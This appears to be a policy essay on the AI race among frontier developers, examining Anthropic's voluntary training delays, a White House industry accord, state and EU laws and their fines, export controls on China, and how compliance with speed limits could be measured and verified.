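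A company loses nothing by saying that everyone should slow down. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The race models predict this apparent hypocrisy even from a company that sincerely wants a common rule, because it gains by racing until there is one.

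### What a developer can do alone

On 30 November Amodei announced some restraint that rivals had not agreed to match. Anthropic is delaying its next model, and it now waits 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety work is exempt. If a developer trained a new frontier model every six months, the wait would take up about 8% of that time. Research would slow by less than 8%, because the developer could keep using the older model during the wait.

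The company is not short of money. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest share offering in history. It has also kept its smaller research projects running, which should make up for some of the delay. But it risks losing its place among the leaders. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol by late November.

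Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can also lead its rivals to act more responsibly, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. A reputation for safety may therefore offset part of the disadvantage of being careful.

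The evidence for this is one chief executive's account of his own company. Dario Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no total. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, suggests that some candidates praise whatever Anthropic is known for because they want to fit in there.

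Copying a rival's safety practice is also much easier than copying its delay. OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day without postponing anything. Amodei has concluded that voluntary action isn't enough. UA.News quotes him as saying the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law".

### Who would gain from a slowdown

The investors David Sacks and Michael Burry suspect the companies of self-interest. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on the biggest models may not be the best way to win customers. If every developer slowed down together, each could spend less on its next model without falling behind its rivals. But customers would wait longer for better products, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to that.

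The details of a proposal can show whom it is meant to help, though a motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he thinks a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted protection from competitors and courts would ask for nearly the opposite, a single weak federal law that replaced the states' laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

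Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about newcomers. He argues that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let those companies shape the rules and keep others out. He also says Amodei never explains who would supervise the officials who could stop a model.

Amodei would apply his law only to frontier developers, so most small companies would pay nothing directly, but a company about to join the leaders would face the whole burden at once. Fixed costs, such as audits, do more to keep newcomers out than costs that grow with the amount of computing, such as monitoring. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion and 20% at one with sales of $50 million. Monitoring that adds a fifth to a developer's computing bill, as OpenAI's does for the work it covers, burdens both companies about equally.

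### The rival outside the agreement

President Trump objects to slowing down because of China. A rule that binds only American companies ends the race between them but shortens their lead over everyone else. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

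His answer is to slow China down as well, by restricting exports of chips and limiting Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. In Armstrong's terms, these measures increase Δ, and American developers could then use some of the larger lead to work on safety. But a country under such restrictions may feel more enmity, which in the same model makes it keener to cut corners.

A lead of 6 to 12 months also leaves limited room for delay. If each new generation of American models came three months late, the lead would shrink by half a year after two generations. An agreement with China would be worth more than either side's restraint alone, but each government would fear that the other was secretly cheating. Amodei has welcomed the hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps after an accident, but it does much less than a joint limit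 on speed would.

### An accord without a speed limit

The American government's own response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

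- monitoring of its models in training and use, including measures to keep them from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The accord has no penalties and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, names neither a common auditor nor a standard testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions open. He writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to law.

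In Gan's model, such an agreement might make AI safer but not slower, because audits can push companies to spend more on safety without reducing what each gains from arriving first. Even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Huang and Trump would not object to leaving speed alone, since neither wants to limit it.

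The signatories said it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

### Laws that bind every developer

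Some laws already apply to all the large developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has broadly similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever those companies are based.

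California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. A company with sales of $40 billion a year, roughly what the press reported for OpenAI in August, takes that in about 13 minutes. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of sales. The European fine might deter a company that could get ahead of a rival by ignoring the rules, but the company would hardly notice California's.

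None of these laws limits how fast companies develop AI. They spread the cost of assessments and reports across developers, which removes one reason to skimp on them. A developer that delays a model because of what an assessment found still bears that delay alone.

Amodei's proposed federal law would also impose delays. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work. For a developer with a new model every six months, the wait would take up between a third and a half of the time between models. Every American frontier developer would face the same wait,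 so none would fall behind its American rivals by obeying.

A limit also has to be set on something measurable. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no values. In a separate essay on the same day, Altman and Brockman suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which may be even harder to define. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had earlier proposed tracking perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Better models have lower perplexity. It measures pretraining precisely, but a company could keep it level and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning afterwards.

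Somebody also has to check that rivals are following the rules, because a company that suspects the others of cheating has the same reason to race as before. Embedded evaluators could do this without publishing what they see. They might also avoid the harm that information causes in Armstrong's model if they told rivals only whether a company was following the rules, not how close it was to the next breakthrough. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the full access an employee has, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect.
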